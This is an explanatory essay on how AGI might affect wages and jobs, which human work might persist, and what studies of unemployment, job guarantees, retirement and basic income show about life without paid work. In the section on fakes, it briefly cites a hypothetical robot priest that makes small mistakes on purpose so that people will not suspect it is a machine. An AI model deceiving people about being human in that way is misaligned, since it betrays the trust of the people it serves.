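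This wage is also exactly what workers in Korinek and Suh's model would earn if there were no machines. Their result is therefore compatible with Restrepo's proof that total wages can't fall below the level of a world without compute. In Korinek and Suh's AGI scenarios, wages fall all the way to the equivalent level. Workers used to earning much more would hardly feel protected by that floor.

### Wages below the cost of living

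Wages can fall further if land or minerals are scarce. Korinek and Suh add a scarce resource to their business-as-usual scenario and assume that its owners receive 10 per cent of income. The scarcity holds back investment, so automation eventually outpaces the build-up of capital. Wages peak after about 10 years, even though there are always some tasks machines can't do, and after about 25 years human labour is no longer scarcer than machinery.

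In the long run, a worker in this version earns only what it costs to own a machine that does the same work, including interest and wear. That cost doesn't depend on how much a person needs to live on. If the machine costs $2 an hour, a person who works 40 hours a week can't earn more than $80. A minimum wage of $15 wouldn't help her, because employers would use the machine.

Machines took over most of the work done by horses in the twentieth century. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915, and about 3 million by 1960. Horses presumably still had a comparative advantage in pulling some loads, but for most jobs their work was no longer worth their feed and stabling. Unlike horses, people can vote, own property and receive income from other sources, which may keep them alive but doesn't raise the market value of their work.

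$80 might still buy a lot if robots made everything, because clothes, medicines and furniture could become extremely cheap. But rent depends partly on the price of land, and food prices depend on land and energy, which the AI economy may also need. Wages would be most likely to fall below subsistence if AI lowered the price of labour much faster than the price of food and housing.

Some work might hold its value for longer. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that this depends on how easily someone can measure the result, rather than on how much skill the work takes. On this view, pay for measurable tasks falls towards the cost of compute. Even a highly trained tax adviser could earn less, because a computer can check a tax return. Pay for work in unpredictable situations has to rise with the productivity of the whole economy, but only until somebody finds a way to measure that work.

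In other models, workers fare better while automation is incomplete. In *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), more AI lowers wages only if firms can replace workers with it much more easily than existing estimates suggest. Within the range of those estimates, wages rise, but output rises faster, so the labour share falls. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) estimates that more automation would raise average wages, though it might increase inequality and cut pay in some sectors.

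These estimates are useful for the next few years, but they come from economies in which employers couldn't do without people. If AGI can do any job, firms will be able to replace workers much more easily. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) considers an economy approaching that point and finds that labour income depends on the product of three factors: the share of tasks that still need people, how far technology helps people with those tasks, and how productive the rest of the economy is. People could therefore still earn good wages when only 1 per cent of tasks need them, if the other two factors grew quickly enough.

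### How scarce compute could protect jobs

So far, there isn't nearly enough compute to replace everyone. Restrepo puts the world's total capacity at about 10^21 operations a second, which matches the brains of between 1,000 and 100,000 people by his estimates. As long as compute is this scarce, its owners have more valuable uses for it than replacing waiters.

Thompson and colleagues think computing power could stay scarce for a long time. The performance of ordinary processors grew by 52 per cent a year in 1994–2003, but by only 4 per cent a year in 2015–2018. The parallel chips that AI runs on have kept improving for longer, but they face the same physical limits. Thompson and colleagues also cite an analysis of jobs that computer vision could already do, which estimated that people would remain cheaper in some of them for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year. The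 analysis covered vision systems available by 2024, and general-purpose models may have changed the costs since then.

Stiefenhofer reaches a similar conclusion with a different model in *Artificial General Intelligence and the Social Contract*. If the cost of adding more AI rises steeply as its quantity grows, the economy eventually stops adding it, and people keep an economic role. If the cost rises slowly enough, AI keeps accumulating, and both wages and employment collapse.

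Better algorithms weaken this protection because they let the same chips do more. According to Thompson and colleagues, algorithmic improvements between 2014 and 2023 helped language models as much as a 22,000-fold increase in training compute would have. Similar gains in how efficiently AI runs would lower CEU, and so lower the most anyone would pay a person, even if chips never improved again.

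Whether compute or algorithms hold AI back also affects how suddenly wages change. Restrepo compares two extreme cases. In a *compute-binding transition*, the algorithms for a task already exist, but there isn't enough compute to make automating it worthwhile. Firms begin with the tasks that need the least compute. Suppose an accountant does bookkeeping, audits and negotiations with the tax office. When machines start on the bookkeeping, her wage drifts down for a while as accountants gradually move to the other two tasks. Once they have all moved, it rises again. Machines take over the negotiations last, when her wage has reached the cost of replacing her. Her wage never drops suddenly, and the total wages of all workers rise throughout.

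In an *algorithm-binding transition*, compute is plentiful, and firms automate each task as soon as someone works out how. If the negotiations are the last task to be automated, accountants who specialise in them may earn a large premium for years. When a new model can negotiate, that premium disappears at once, because the accountants have no other task to move to. Restrepo thinks inequality could rise sharply during the transition, as some groups lose income while others earn more because their skills are temporarily scarce.

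Lichtenberg (2026), in *A Yale economist says AGI won't automate most jobs*, sees signs of this second pattern in American building trades. Construction workers on data centres average about $81,800 a year, roughly 32 per cent more than those on other sites. That fits the theory, but a boom in any other kind of building, such as hospitals, would probably have raised electricians' pay too.

### Jobs and pay in exposed occupations in 2026

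The most detailed evidence on jobs comes from the payroll company ADP. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed a fixed set of American firms that together employed between 3.5 and 5 million people. They ranked occupations by how many of their tasks AI could do or help with, and compared employment in November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, with employment in June 2026.

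They found no general loss of jobs. Total employment at the firms rose by about 6 per cent, and by about 4 per cent in the most exposed fifth of occupations. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 per cent in the more exposed occupations and grew by about 10 per cent in the less exposed ones. Young workers' employment in the more exposed occupations was therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the less exposed ones. There was no comparable gap among older workers.

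Firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing existing staff, and base pay hardly changed. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, while employment was flat or rising in occupations where people use it to help with their own work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI can more easily replace the textbook knowledge graduates have than knowledge gained from experience.

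Fortune (2026) reports that critics have blamed the employment gap for young workers on high interest rates, excessive hiring by technology firms during the pandemic and the effects of remote work. The gap remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out technology firms or allow for interest rates and remote work. But it shrinks when they allow for education, and some of the difference between occupations began before ChatGPT. Their own summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), adds that the gap is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys, and does not claim to have shown that AI caused it. A policy brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research notes that other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young people in the United States and Britain.

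Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for the effect in a government household survey and didn't find it. Unemployment among recent graduates in the summer of 2026 did not rise significantly compared with earlier summers, older graduates or young people without degrees. The result was the same when they counted people who wanted a job but weren't looking for one. Both studies could be right, because a graduate who can't find work as a programmer may take a job in a shop and so be missing from the exposed occupation without being unemployed.

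The evidence on pay is less clear. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a study for the investment firm Apollo, compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025. It reports a 6.7 per cent decline in real wage growth in occupations that use AI heavily, and no detectable effect on employment. The decline was 10.7 per cent for the lowest-paid quarter of workers, while top earners showed no significant effect. This is nearly the reverse of what Brynjolfsson and colleagues found. Averages for whole occupations could hide a fall in junior hiring, but that wouldn't explain why only one of the studies finds an effect on pay. EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that an October analysis by the Yale Budget Lab found no clear link between AI use and employment.

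On balance, AI has probably made it harder for some young people to start careers in exposed occupations, but it hasn't yet reduced the overall demand for human work. Such data can show whether AI is mainly replacing workers or helping them, and whether employers respond by cutting jobs or pay. Over several more years, they might also show which of Restrepo's transitions is closer to the truth. The gap for young workers has widened steadily, which looks more like gradual adjustment than a sudden break, but firms can be slow to adopt new systems that already work.

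Payroll data from 2026 cannot test whether machines will be able to do every task, whether compute will grow without limit, or whether land and energy will be plentiful enough to protect wages. Several good years for workers would not refute Korinek and Suh's model, in which wages can rise until machines do most tasks and then fall steeply. A falling labour share would also be ambiguous, because it precedes the wage collapse in their model but accompanies lasting wage growth in the more optimistic models.

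## Which occupations might stay with people

The ceiling on wages applies only if a machine can supply the same thing as the worker it replaces. Sometimes it can't, however much computing power its owner has, because the customer wants a human being. For example, some couples hire a string quartet for their wedding even though they could play a recording.

In *What Will Remain for People to Do?*, the economist Daniel Susskind considers a world in which machines do every economically useful task more productively than people. He gives three reasons why people might still have paid work: replacing them may cost more than it saves, others may believe a human ought to do the job, and customers may prefer a human.

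| Why a human stays | Examples | What could end it |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement costs too much | Cleaners, roofers, electricians in old houses | Cheaper robots |
| Morality or law requires a human | Judges, elected politicians, doctors who answer for a decision | New laws, or far better results from machines |
| Customers want a human | Carers, teachers, waiters, musicians, potters | A change of taste, or convincing imitations |

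Some occupations belong in more than one row. For example, a Catholic may believe that only a priest can hear her confession, and may also like her particular priest.

### When replacement costs more than it saves

Robots can already fold laundry more productively than people, Susskind notes, but a cleaner costs much less. Reasons of this kind protect a great many jobs today, though perhaps not for long. Korinek and Juelfs (2022), in *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work*, work out how long the protection would last if the cost of replacing a worker halved every two years. The number of years until the machine costs less than keeping a person alive is

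2 × log₂(cost of the machine / cost of subsistence)

If a machine costs $1 billion and its cost halves every two years, it will take about 40 years to fall to the cost of subsistence, taken here as $1,000. A machine that costs $1 million will take only about 20. Computer chips have improved at roughly this rate for decades, but motors and batteries may not.

Firms might also start to turn people away even if they would work for very little. In a June 2026 podcast discussion, the host, Dwarkesh Patel, suggested that firms will eventually organise production around AI systems that think thousands of times faster than people. A human in the middle of such a process would slow it down and introduce errors.

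### Work that morality or law reserves for people

Some philosophers think that only humans can exercise moral judgement, or that only a human can take responsibility for a decision. Tasioulas, whom Susskind quotes, sees a kind of solidarity when one rational being judges another. None of these arguments depends on humans judging better than machines.

Other arguments for keeping people in these jobs do depend on how well machines perform. People sometimes say that a human should decide because a human can explain the decision. Susskind thinks this argument will fail, because a doctor pressed to explain a diagnosis may appeal to instinct, and a machine might give clearer reasons. Any argument that gives weight to results has the same weakness, since the machine's results could become good enough to outweigh everything else. Someone who cares only about who decides can keep insisting on a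 human however good machines become. But if machine judges convicted far fewer innocent people, that person would have to defend the extra wrongful convictions under human judges.

Korinek and Juelfs use the term *nostalgic jobs* for work that people would give to humans just because they are human, even if machines did it better and more cheaply. Their examples are priests, judges and lawmakers. They suspect that insisting on humans in such roles may come to seem "brutish" if machines prove more accurate and more humane.

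The law also protects jobs through liability and licensing. Alex Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, told Patel that a lawyer's clients pay partly for someone to take responsibility for the work, and that licensing rules also keep people in the job. A hospital may want a doctor who can lose her licence if she is careless. But a company can accept liability for a machine, as carmakers do for faulty brakes.

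The other guest, Philip Trammell, head of economics at the research group Epoch AI, expects all such protections to be temporary, because political systems have changed many times and those run efficiently by AI would tend to outcompete the rest. The protections could still last a very long time, just as Britain has kept a monarch for centuries after it stopped needing one to govern.

Law and custom may reserve some jobs for people, but not many. Britain has one monarch and 650 members of the House of Commons. Courts and churches employ more people, but still a small part of the workforce. A law that requires a human decision may also require little human work, since one judge could sign a hundred judgments a day if machines drafted them.

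### Work that customers want a person to do

Customers' preference for human work could protect far more jobs. Susskind describes three reasons for it. People want empathy, and they enjoy watching others reach the limits of human ability, which is one reason chess still draws spectators. They also find beauty in knowing that a human made something, as visitors to the Sistine Chapel do when they remember that a man painted the ceiling.

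Susskind warns that professionals tend to overestimate the demand for empathy. Many people who used to deal with a friendly cashier or an accountant they knew wanted only to pay for their groceries or file their tax returns, and they now use automated checkouts and tax software. He distinguishes between understanding what somebody feels and feeling it with them. Machines are already good at the first, but he sees no progress on the second. A dying man who wants somebody to share his distress, not just respond to it skilfully, therefore has a reason to want a human at his bedside. Susskind thinks the same may be true of some people who turn to a teacher, a psychologist or a member of the clergy.

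### Why richer people might buy more human work

In *What will be scarce?* (2026), Imas bases a forecast for the whole economy on people's preference for human providers. He calls goods and services whose value depends partly on a human having provided them the *relational sector*. It includes nursing, teaching, therapy, childcare and hospitality as well as art and crafts. If AI makes everything else cheap, he expects people to spend much of the money they save on this sector.

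The argument depends on *income elasticity*, which measures how strongly demand for something responds to income:

income elasticity = percentage change in demand / percentage change in income

Suppose a household earns $50,000 a year and spends $6,000 on groceries and $2,000 in restaurants. Its income rises by 10 per cent while prices stay the same. If it spends 4 per cent more on groceries, the income elasticity of groceries is 0.4, and their share of its income falls from 12 per cent to about 11.3 per cent. If it spends 15 per cent more in restaurants, the elasticity of restaurant meals is 1.5, and their share rises from 4 per cent to about 4.2 per cent. As people get richer, goods with an elasticity above 1 take up a growing share of their spending.

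Farming shows how large the effect can be. It employed about 40 per cent of American workers in 1900 and employs less than 2 per cent now, although Americans eat more than they did then. Falling food prices contributed, because people don't eat proportionally more when food gets cheaper. But according to Imas, a 2021 study by Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri found that rising incomes explain over 75 per cent of such shifts between sectors, and changes in relative prices only about a quarter. This supports his argument, because rising incomes could move spending towards human services even if machines improved as fast in those services as elsewhere.

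However, the study shows that richer people buy more services, not that they want more human contact, since services also include film streaming and online banking. Imas also points to American spending in 2022, when the richest fifth of households spent about 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth overall, and an even higher multiple on categories such as dining out, entertainment and education. But a rich family that pays for a tutor may value the contact with the tutor or may only want better exam results.

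Starbucks is his main example of a business that went back to employing people. It automated more of its coffee-making and cut staff, then decided this was a mistake and began hiring more baristas per store. Its chief executive gave the credit to handwritten notes on cups, ceramic cups and comfortable seats, though only the notes need a barista.

Imas argues that workers' share of national income could shrink and still be substantial. He is more worried about poorer countries, which have fewer rich customers at home for human services and could lose their export markets if rich countries automate production of the goods they now import.

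### Experiments on exclusivity and human origin

Imas believes demand for relational goods will be hard to satisfy because people want what others want and can't have. A person can eat only so much, but can always want something her neighbours lack. Imas and Madarász tested this in *Superiority-Seeking and the Preference for Exclusion* (2024) with 118 volunteers from a university pool.

Each participant earned $15 for an unrelated task and could use it to buy a T-shirt made specially for the laboratory. Participants sat in groups of four, six or eight and wrote down the most they would pay. The experimenter then drew a price between $1 and $15, and everyone who had bid more bought a shirt at that price. Nobody could gain by bidding more or less than the shirt was worth to them, and since there were enough shirts for everyone, participants weren't competing with each other.

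In some sessions, the experimenter first rolled a twelve-sided die to pick people who would not be allowed to bid. This excluded one person in a group of four, two in a group of six and three in a group of eight. Imas and Madarász predicted that the others would then bid

bid = *v* + α × *E*

where *v* is what the shirt itself is worth to the bidder, *E* is how much more she expects the keenest excluded person to value it than she does, and α is how much she enjoys having what that person can't.

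The median bid was $5 when the die roll had excluded people and $2.50 when it hadn't. The averages differed by $1.69, a gap that would arise by chance about three times in a hundred if exclusion made no difference. Because the exclusion was random, the remaining bidders could learn nothing from it about the shirt's quality. Imas and Madarász found that random exclusion also raised bids substantially in auctions, although having fewer rivals should normally lower them.

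The sample was small, and the shirts had nothing to do with human craft. A fully automated factory could profit from the same desire by making limited-edition trainers. To connect exclusivity with human work, Imas relies on a later experiment with Graelin Mandel, in which people bid real money for art prints. Bidders heard that either a person or AI had made the print, and that it was either the only copy or one of many. Imas reports that being the only copy raised the value of human work by 44 per cent and of AI work by 21 per cent. He thinks people regard anything made by AI as easy to reproduce, even when they hear that only one copy exists.

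Two months later he described the result differently to Patel, saying the number of copies made no difference to what people would pay for the AI print. On either account, being unique added more to what people would pay for human work than for AI work. But the experiment measured what people would pay for a picture on one occasion, which is little evidence of whether they would pay more for a human nurse year after year.

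### A far better machine doctor

Restrepo doubts that people would still prefer humans if AI were sufficiently better at the work. He imagines an AI system that uses vast amounts of computing power to diagnose and treat illness, and asks whether anyone would keep a sick child away from it because it lacked "the human touch".

Few parents would refuse the machine, but in Restrepo's example the result matters enormously and the person choosing isn't the patient. Someone who likes chatting to her hairdresser loses much less by turning down a slightly better haircut. Restrepo's other example is a machine therapist that knows its patient perfectly, never tires and is available at any hour. A patient would probably choose it to get rid of panic attacks, but might not if he wanted another person to know what he had been through.

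Parents could also have both a machine to treat their child and a nurse to hold her hand. Imas told Patel that he has this sort of job in mind. A doctor's work includes paperwork, phone calls and diagnosis. Even if machines did all of that, patients might pay more for a person to explain the diagnosis and support them.

That would preserve a job, but it might not preserve a doctor's skill or salary. A kind person can comfort patients without ten years of medical training. Pay could fall as it did in Imas's example of warehouse workers, when software began to manage the stock and more people could do the job. Hospitals might employ more people at bedsides than they do now and pay them much less than doctors.

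### Fakes and changing tastes

Nostalgic jobs also require that customers can tell a human from a machine. Korinek and Juelfs imagine a robot priest that understands people better than any human priest and makes small mistakes on purpose so that nobody suspects it is a machine. Sellers have more to gain from passing off machine work as human when customers pay more for human work.

Certification can help. The law on Harris Tweed works partly because inspectors can visit the weavers. It would be much harder to prove that a novelist wrote every sentence herself, or that a therapist on the phone is a person. Face-to-face work is easier to verify, at least until robots can pass for people.

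Even customers who can tell human work from machine work may stop caring which they get. Susskind thinks better results could gradually overcome the taste for human work, and that people might even come to prefer machines. A listener might be more moved by music from a system that had learned from all recorded human experience than by the work of one composer.

Imas gave Patel an evolutionary reason to expect the preference to last. People who like human company are more likely to find partners and have children, so later generations should inherit the preference. Patel replied that this depends on how people reproduce in the future. Evolution is also slow, but shoppers got used to automated checkouts in only a few years.

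### Trammell's case against a large human sector

Trammell accepts that a mild preference for human work could, in principle, be enough to give workers most of the national income. In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), he illustrates this with a formula for how satisfied people are:

*u* = 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

In a simple model, machine-made goods can give each person at most 10 units of satisfaction in total, and human work at most 1. Each extra machine-made good adds less satisfaction than the one before, so the price of these goods falls sharply as machines produce more. If the amount of human work per person stays at 1 unit and prices reflect what one more unit is worth to buyers, human work receives about 9 per cent of spending when there is 1 unit of machine-made goods per person, 52 per cent when there are 5 and 99 per cent when there are 10.

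Trammell doesn't expect spending to shift to work done by people, mainly because inventors keep coming up with new things to buy. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have predicted that people would eventually have all the horses, cheese and yurts they wanted, and would spend the rest of their money on singers. A thousand years later, singers still receive almost none of what people spend, because people now buy cars and phones. The original Coca-Cola had over half of American soda sales in 1940 and has less than a fifth today because other companies invented more drinks, not because people stopped liking it. AI could invent new goods faster than people ever have.

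He adds that human services take up the customer's time. A concert takes up an evening, and if machines provided far better entertainment, a listener might stay at home even if the concert were free. Some passengers already prefer Waymo's driverless taxis, and he doubts they would switch to a human driver to save the fare.

Human work would also compete for spending with other scarce things, such as minerals and natural beaches. In the United States, mining accounts for 1.2 per cent of the economy, slightly more than arts, entertainment and recreation combined. The very rich may prefer to compete by owning things. Patel observed that Mark Zuckerberg hires martial arts instructors and dancers but keeps most of his fortune in Meta shares. People who would rather invest than spend tend to accumulate more wealth, so their tastes will have more influence on demand.

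In the podcast discussion, Imas objected that performers are the wrong comparison, because the relational sector includes parts of much more common jobs, such as a doctor's conversation with a patient. This is a good reply to the example of the Mongolian singers. But the size of health care and education today doesn't show how much people value human contact, since hospitals and schools have had to employ humans.

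Imas acknowledges that the data to settle this don't exist. He would like researchers to ask people how much more they would pay to have a human do each part of a service. Patel points out that such surveys couldn't cover automated goods that nobody has invented yet.

Trammell's argument is about labour's share of income, so he could be right without workers becoming poor. He leaves open whether wages would rise, but thinks they could fall to zero if human services came to seem a waste of the customer's time.

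### Who would get the work, and who would pay

Exclusivity spreads work unevenly. Diners value a table at a famous restaurant partly because other people can't get one, while an equally good cook nearby has empty seats. Trammell's Forethought essay acknowledges that workers' share of income might stay up only because a few star entertainers earn so much, while typical wages shrink to a small fraction of income. Care would spread work more widely, because one person can look after only a few children or patients at a time.

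Customers also need money. Patel noted that people would spend part of their income on one another's services and part on machine-made goods, but that machines have no reason to buy coffee from a human barista. Money would therefore keep leaving the human economy. If people spent half their income on one another's services, each dollar of dividends or benefits would support one dollar of wages. If they spent a tenth, it would support only 11 cents. Without any dividends or benefits, people could still trade services with one another but could not buy machine-made goods.

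If only a few people owned the machines, everyone else would have to compete to serve those owners. Korinek and Juelfs favour an unconditional basic income, partly because people who can afford to refuse a bad job can demand better pay and conditions. With that income, people could work as guides or carers because they liked it. But the taste for exclusion might make a basic income harder to introduce, since Imas and Madarász argue that it also helps explain why some people oppose redistribution.

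An economy that paid mainly for human company would favour people whose company others enjoy. In *At least you're likable*, Willemyns compares Imas's forecast with "Nosedive", an episode of *Black Mirror* in which people rate each other after every encounter and need a high score to succeed. Everyone in the episode competes in the same ranking, but Willemyns thinks a relational economy needn't work that way. A hospice, a climbing school and a jazz club need staff with different qualities, so someone who would make a poor waiter might still do well elsewhere.

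Even with many rankings, shy or abrasive people would lose a protection that skill now gives them. An accountant whom nobody likes can keep her clients by getting their taxes right, but she would soon be out of work as a paid companion. Customers also have prejudices about age, accent and race, and Imas and Madarász suggest that the pleasure of excluding others may itself motivate discrimination.

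## How people have fared without paid work

An accountant who lost her clients to a machine would lose her fees, her colleagues, a reason to get up in the morning and her professional standing. A government could replace the income, and a choir or a football club could replace some of the company, but neither would help much if she missed being useful. People who lose their jobs usually lose all of these things at once, so a simple comparison with people in work can't show which loss does the harm. It can't even show that losing the job did the harm, because depression can lead to job loss as well as result from it.

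### Marienthal

The most famous study of life without work describes Marienthal, a village that had grown up around a textile mill about twenty miles south-east of Vienna. Nearly every family lost its livelihood when the mill closed in 1929. A team of psychologists studied the village more than two years later, and Jahoda, Lazarsfeld and Zeisel report the findings in *Marienthal*, first published in German in 1933. Of the village's 478 families, 367 depended entirely on the dole, according to a notice of the book by Beaumont (1934). Incomes averaged about a quarter of normal wages.

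The villagers had far more free time than before but did less with it. Loans from the workers' library fell by 49 per cent between 1929 and 1931, even though the library had stopped charging. The main socialist newspaper lost 60 per cent of its subscribers despite offering a cheap rate for the unemployed, while a lighter paper that cost more lost only 27 per cent. Weeds covered the paths of the park that the village had once been proud of.

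The researchers watched from behind a window and counted how often people stopped as they walked along the main street. Of 68 men, 39 stopped at least three times, but only 3 of 32 women did. Most of the men no longer carried a watch. When the researchers asked them to write down what they had done in each hour of a day, some listed only a five-minute task for a whole hour. One man's entry for the end of his morning was "In the meantime midday comes around."

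The women still had households to run, on much less money, and they kept their sense of time. Jahoda and colleagues describe them as "merely unpaid, not really unemployed". Yet many wanted to go back to the mill, even though working there had meant doing the housework late at night after a full shift. One woman, aged 29, said that it was not only for the money, and that alone between her own four walls she wasn't really alive. Her family needed her all day, but that was evidently not enough for her.

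The researchers classed about a hundred families as unbroken, resigned, in despair or apathetic. How well a family coped closely tracked its income. The unbroken families had about 34 schillings a month per adult, counting each child as part of an adult, while the families in the two worst groups had between 19 and 25. One seven-year-old missed eight days of school because he had no shoes. Marienthal therefore can't show how much of the listlessness came from having no work and how much from having almost no money.

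Jahoda spent much of her later career on what a job provides besides pay. In a passage quoted by Kasy and Lehner (2025), in *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal*, she lists five needs that employment meets:

- a structure for the day and the week;
- contact with a wider circle of people;
- a shared purpose, in which people can feel useful;
- status, or a recognised place in society;
- regular activity.

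Psychologists call these the *latent functions* of work, because people take jobs mainly for the wage and get the rest as a by-product. Jahoda's list makes the question about the accountant testable.

### Work compared with the same money

To separate the effects of work from those of pay, an experiment has to give people the same money whether or not they have a job. *The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (Hussam, Kelley and colleagues, 2022) reports such an experiment among Rohingya refugees from Myanmar living in camps in Bangladesh, where they have no legal right to work. A typical man in the study spent two and a half hours a day completely idle, and 78 per cent of participants scored as depressed on a standard questionnaire.

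The researchers randomly assigned 149 blocks of the camps, with five participants in each, to three groups:

| Group | What participants did | Weekly pay |
|---|---|---|
| Control | A five-minute survey each week | 50 taka ($0.60) |
| Cash | The same survey | 450 taka ($5.30) |
| Work | The survey and about three days of work a week | About 450 taka |

The job lasted eight weeks. Four times a day, each worker recorded what fifteen neighbours were doing by ticking pictures on a sheet. This took about two and a half hours a day. The researchers told workers that aid organisations would use the information to provide better services.

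Work raised an index of mental and social well-being by 0.21 units compared with the control group. Cash raised it by 0.06, which could easily have been chance. Depression fell by 0.24 standard deviations among the workers, compared with 0.15 in an earlier year-long programme in the same camps that included 44 weeks of counselling. Workers also did better on memory and arithmetic tests, where they could hardly have improved their scores just by trying to please an interviewer.

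After the eight weeks, the researchers offered the workers one more week, and about 70 per cent were willing to work it without pay. Most of those still chose the unpaid work when they could instead have received 200 taka, roughly the average participant's savings before the study, for answering a short survey.

So people miss more than income, at least in the camps. The researchers were less sure what made the difference, but several items on Jahoda's list seem to have mattered little. Giving some workers a calendar of their working days had no effect. Workers had only about half a conversation more per day than people who received cash. The workers who had been most idle beforehand gained no more than the rest.

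The clearest change was in how people saw their place in the family. Hussam and colleagues asked participants to rank themselves against the person who brought the most value to the family. Men ranked themselves higher after working for 450 taka and lower after receiving the same amount without work, while women ranked themselves higher in both cases. The community expects men to provide, and the men apparently felt that the money counted only if they had earned it.

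The benefit also depended on doing the work, not just having the job, since workers' well-being declined with each day after their last shift. But the researchers had presented the counting to all the workers as useful, so the experiment can't show whether openly pointless work would have helped as much. A worker who knew that a camera could do the counting might have felt differently.

### The job guarantee at Gramatneusiedl

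Ninety years after the original study of unemployment in Marienthal, researchers returned to study the effects of offering people work. From October 2020 to March 2024, the public employment service offered a job to everyone who had been out of work for at least nine months in Gramatneusiedl, the municipality that includes Marienthal. Nobody who received an offer after the preparatory training turned it down, although there was no penalty for refusing.

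Some participants joined ordinary firms with a wage subsidy. More worked for a new social enterprise as carpenters, gardeners or tailors. A man of 60 with several degrees, who had made more than 600 unsuccessful job applications, began to document the village's history. A former canteen worker took an office job at an undertaker's and now also paints funeral urns.

Kasy and Lehner matched the first 62 participants in pairs by characteristics such as age, sex, education and health. They then randomly chose one person in each pair to start four months before the other. In February 2021, when half had jobs and half were still waiting, 43 of them answered questions based on Jahoda's list. On a scale from 0 to 1, where higher is better, they scored as follows:

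| | Still waiting | In a job |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom from financial strain | 0.44 | 0.64 |
| Social recognition | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| Activity | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Social contact | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| Shared purpose | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| Time structure | 0.67 | 0.72 |

Only the first two differences are clearly too large to be due to chance, though the difference in activity comes close. General well-being rose from 0.58 to 0.73. The programme had no clear effect on anxiety or depression, in contrast with the refugee camps.

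Unlike the refugees who received cash, the people still waiting for a job had less money than those in work. Participants with jobs had an average of €1,280 a month, and the others had €888. Kasy and Lehner think this gap is unlikely to explain such large effects, and they cite a recent American study in which cash payments did not improve psychological well-being. But about €390 more a month is a large sum to someone living on €888, and the biggest improvement was in financial strain. The results support the refugee experiment but do not repeat its main comparison, which was between work and cash.

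The recognition score came from questions about whether participants were important to their friends and whether friends valued their company. The purpose score came from questions about whether they contributed to society, and its improvement was small enough to be chance. The study had so few answers that it could easily have missed a real effect. Still, both experiments found clearer gains in people's standing with family or friends than in their sense of serving the wider community. Based on the argument from contribution, one would expect the sense of serving the community to improve at least as much.

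People still waiting for their promised jobs also seemed to have higher well-being and social status than similar unemployed people in nearby towns. If so, the promise of a job did some good before the work began, and neither activity nor a daily timetable can explain that benefit. This comparison is less reliable than the experiment because only about a third of the people in the other towns responded.

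### Unemployed people who retire

When an unemployed woman of 64 reaches pension age, she still has no job and her days may look much the same, but people now call her retired. If unemployment hurts because it leaves people without structure, company and activity, this change of label should make little difference.

Being retired rather than unemployed seems to make a large difference to how satisfied people without paid work are with their lives. Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb (2014), in *Changing Identity*, used a survey that followed the same Germans from 1984 to 2009. People who retired from a job were, on average, as satisfied with their lives as before, while people who had been unemployed for a long time became substantially more satisfied when they retired. Marginal Revolution's blog post *What happens when the unemployed retire?* (2014) quotes a summary that puts this gain at about 0.3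 points on a scale from 0 to 10, or about twice what newlyweds gain. The researchers add in a VoxEU column that satisfaction returns to its level before the last spell of unemployment.

They explain this by a social norm that people of working age should have a job if they are able to do one. Those without one fall short of their own and others' expectations, but nobody expects pensioners to work. Hetschko and colleagues found that the gain was larger for men, whom the norm probably affects more. It was also larger for people who didn't choose when to retire, so the gain can't be simply a result of people retiring when they start to feel better.

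Another German survey helps to separate status from the rest of Jahoda's list. Paul and Batinic (2009) questioned 998 people and found that even unskilled manual workers reported more structure, contact, purpose and activity than unemployed people, students, homemakers or pensioners did. Status was the only item on which people with jobs and people outside the labour force did not differ significantly. Pensioners, then, go without much of what Jahoda thought people needed from work, but they keep a respectable status, and those who retire from a job are on average no less satisfied for it.

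There are other possible explanations. Retirement ends the job applications and rejections, and a pension is more secure than unemployment benefit. According to the summary quoted by Marginal Revolution, hope may keep the unemployed unhappy, since they can't settle into a life they expect to leave. The researchers allowed for changes in other circumstances, but a survey can't easily show whether people feel better because they are no longer ashamed or because they have stopped looking for work.

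Either explanation is fairly encouraging about a world without jobs. Harm that comes from a norm might fade once nobody expected anyone to work, and harm that comes from searching might end once people no longer had to search. But people may excuse pensioners from the norm partly because most pensioners have already worked for decades. They might not excuse a man of 30 with a good income and no prospect of a job, even if he called himself retired.

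### Money from lotteries and cash trials

Lottery winners receive money without losing a job. In *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being*, Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020) surveyed Swedish players 5 to 22 years after a draw. Winners of large prizes were more satisfied with their lives than similar players who had won little or nothing, and the difference lasted for more than a decade without shrinking. The effects on happiness and mental health were significantly smaller. According to Stockholm University, the mental health questions covered anxiety, sleep, and whether people felt important and able to solve everyday problems.

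Similarly, the refugees who received cash became more satisfied with their lives, but their mental health hardly changed. Money seems to increase people's satisfaction with their lives more than it improves how they feel from day to day. Neither result shows what happens when money replaces work, since lottery winners can keep their jobs and the refugees had none to give up.

The American trial run by the research group OpenResearch comes closer to basic income, the policy many people propose for a world after AI. Sam Altman had argued that the United States should test a basic income on a small scale before adopting it nationally (Corinth and Mayhew, 2026). OpenAI later provided $24 million of the almost $40 million that the trial paid out, according to the University of Toronto's *Eva Vivalt leads landmark basic income study*.

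*The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) reports on a trial that gave 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years, with no conditions, and gave a control group of 2,000 people $50 a month. The larger payments raised well-being in the first year, but it then fell back to the control group's level. Recipients did somewhat less paid work, and their income from other sources fell by about $2,000 a year. The researchers found no sign that recipients used the time for enough other productive activity to make up for the lost work.

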